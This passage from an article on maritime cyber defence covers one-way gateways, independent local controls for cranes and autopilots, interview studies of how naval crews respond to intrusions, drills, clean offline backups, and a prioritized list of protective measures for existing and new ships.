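An owner can test the gateway by sending traffic from the wrong side and checking that nothing gets through. The result should hold for years because the gateway has no hardware to carry traffic in that direction, so it doesn't rely on settings that someone may change. The main risk is a second connection that bypasses the gateway.

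A one-way gateway cannot carry commands from shore, but iTrust at SUTD treats a continuous connection between ship and shore as the basis of remotely controlled shipping. One officer told Raymaker and colleagues that his team was already driving its vessel remotely, and that if he could do so from a thousand miles away, somebody else could too.

Such a ship can still use a one-way gateway for video and engine readings, which make up most of its traffic. Commands need a separate channel that accepts only a few kinds of message, each with a tag, a counter and an expiry time. These limits make the command channel easier to inspect, but an intruder could still get in through it. The supply ship's boat should work the same way.

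### Local control

Suppose the intruder has passed every barrier so far and the crane's controller obeys him. The independent load limiter still prevents an overload, but not a swing towards people on deck. If the crane turns once a minute with a load 15 metres from its axis, the load moves at:

2π × 15 / 60 ≈ 1.6 metres a second

A deckhand who needs 20 seconds to reach the power switch would be too late, because the load would travel about 31 metres in that time. The pedal should therefore cut the drive and apply the brakes directly when the operator lifts a foot. If that takes one second, the load travels less than two metres before the brakes start to act.

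The pedal needs an operator in the cab. When nobody is using the crane, the crew should switch off its hydraulic pump so that an intruder can't move it.

The intruder has no permitted route to the autopilot. If he found one anyway, the officer could disconnect the autopilot with a switch and steer by hand. The boat has no local control once it is at sea, so it depends on its onboard limits and fallback state until the crew can recover it.

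At anchor, the crew of an older ship can run the same test of local control that yards run on new ships, and should time it. They should also disconnect the power management system and check that the emergency generator still starts. Tierney's experience suggests that it will, but iTrust, SUTD warns that the power management system may contain the generator's controls, so an attack could stop it from starting.

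### How mariners recognise and handle an intrusion

The crew are the last defense after all these measures, and they have to notice that something is wrong. For *Batten the Hatches*, Von Brock, Raymaker and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who had worked on US Navy and Coast Guard ships, and asked what they would do about a false GPS position, a loss of propulsion control in heavy traffic, and a failure of all electronic navigation in a busy channel at night.

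Sixteen people answered these questions, and all but one would first make sure the ship was safe and look for the cause later. Twelve would switch to backup systems and ten would prepare the anchor. One said, "I'd assume it was anything but cyber at first."

This order suits a ship under attack because it takes control away from the intruder even if nobody has recognised him. But Von Brock and colleagues point out that this order may delay containment. Ten of the 16 would restart the affected equipment. Restarting may fix an ordinary fault, but it can erase evidence from the computer's memory and leave the intruder's connection in place. If the ship is safe, the crew should disconnect the equipment from the network before restarting it.

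The answers about detection are more worrying. Eighteen of the 20 said they would recognise an attack by obvious failures, and only six stressed comparing one instrument with another. An intruder who lowered the crane's load reading by 20 percent would cause no obvious failure. Eighteen also said their cyber security training did not distinguish between IT and OT.

The officers in the 2025 study were less prepared. Fourteen of the 21 said their ships had no plan for responding to a cyber attack, and many had only vague instructions to call the IT department. One pointed out that he was asleep or off duty for 12 hours a day. Eight of the ten who had experienced an attack were not confident they could handle another. Only two of the 11 who felt confident or unconcerned had faced one.

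Most of the attacks they described were interference with navigation signals, so their experience is of little use for understanding intruders in a ship's network. Nine of the 21 also had military ties, so the two groups differ less than they first appear to. Both studies rely on interviews rather than observation of crews, and people may act differently when a real alarm sounds.

### Drills and clean backups

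Von Brock and colleagues recommend teaching crews a few simple first actions that fit their existing emergency routines. On the supply ship, a printed card could list these:

1. Steer by hand, secure the crane's load and recall the boat.
2. Turn off the maintenance switch and disconnect the marked network cables.
3. Compare the screens with gauges that don't use the network.
4. Call the company on a phone that doesn't use the affected network.

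The crew should pull only cables that an earlier test has shown are safe to disconnect. A good drill includes a false reading as well as a dead screen. The instructor could cover the crane's real load gauge, give the operator a wrong figure, and see whether anyone checks it. The crew should also run the drill once while the most knowledgeable officer is asleep.

After regaining control, the crew has to restore the machine's software and settings, but a recent backup may contain the intruder's changes. If the ship keeps 14 daily backups and the intruder entered 30 days ago, all 14 are suspect. The ship should also keep monthly copies and the maker's original signed software, on storage that nobody can reach over the network.

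If the intruder can still log in, he can take control of the crane again after it is restored. Before restoring it, the ship must end all remote sessions, replace the stolen password and change any keys he may have copied.

The crew should test the backup by restoring it to a spare controller, or to the crane itself in port, and then comparing the load limits with the printed table in the manual.

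### Where to start

On an existing ship, the owner should begin with measures that need little new equipment and work against many kinds of intruder:

1. Test local control with the networks disconnected, and fix whatever fails.
2. Keep remote maintenance switched off by default, replace shared and default passwords, and require a second factor.
3. Trace the cables and separate the machinery from the office and crew internet.
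4. Make clean offline backups, restore one, and hold a drill.
5. Install one-way gateways for monitoring data.
6. Add keyed commands and signed updates when replacing equipment.

An uncrewed boat is an exception to the last item. Its radio link needs keyed commands before the next launch, because anyone within range can transmit to it.

On a new ship, the designer should begin with whatever would be hardest to change after delivery:

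1. Wire the safety systems and local controls so that they work without the network.
2. Divide the network into zones, write the list of permitted messages, and install one-way gateways where data only needs to leave.
3. Buy controllers that can check commands and updates, and plan how the crew will replace their keys.
4. Build in the maintenance switch, individual accounts and protected logs.
5. Have the crew practise isolating, operating and restoring each machine before the ship leaves the yard.
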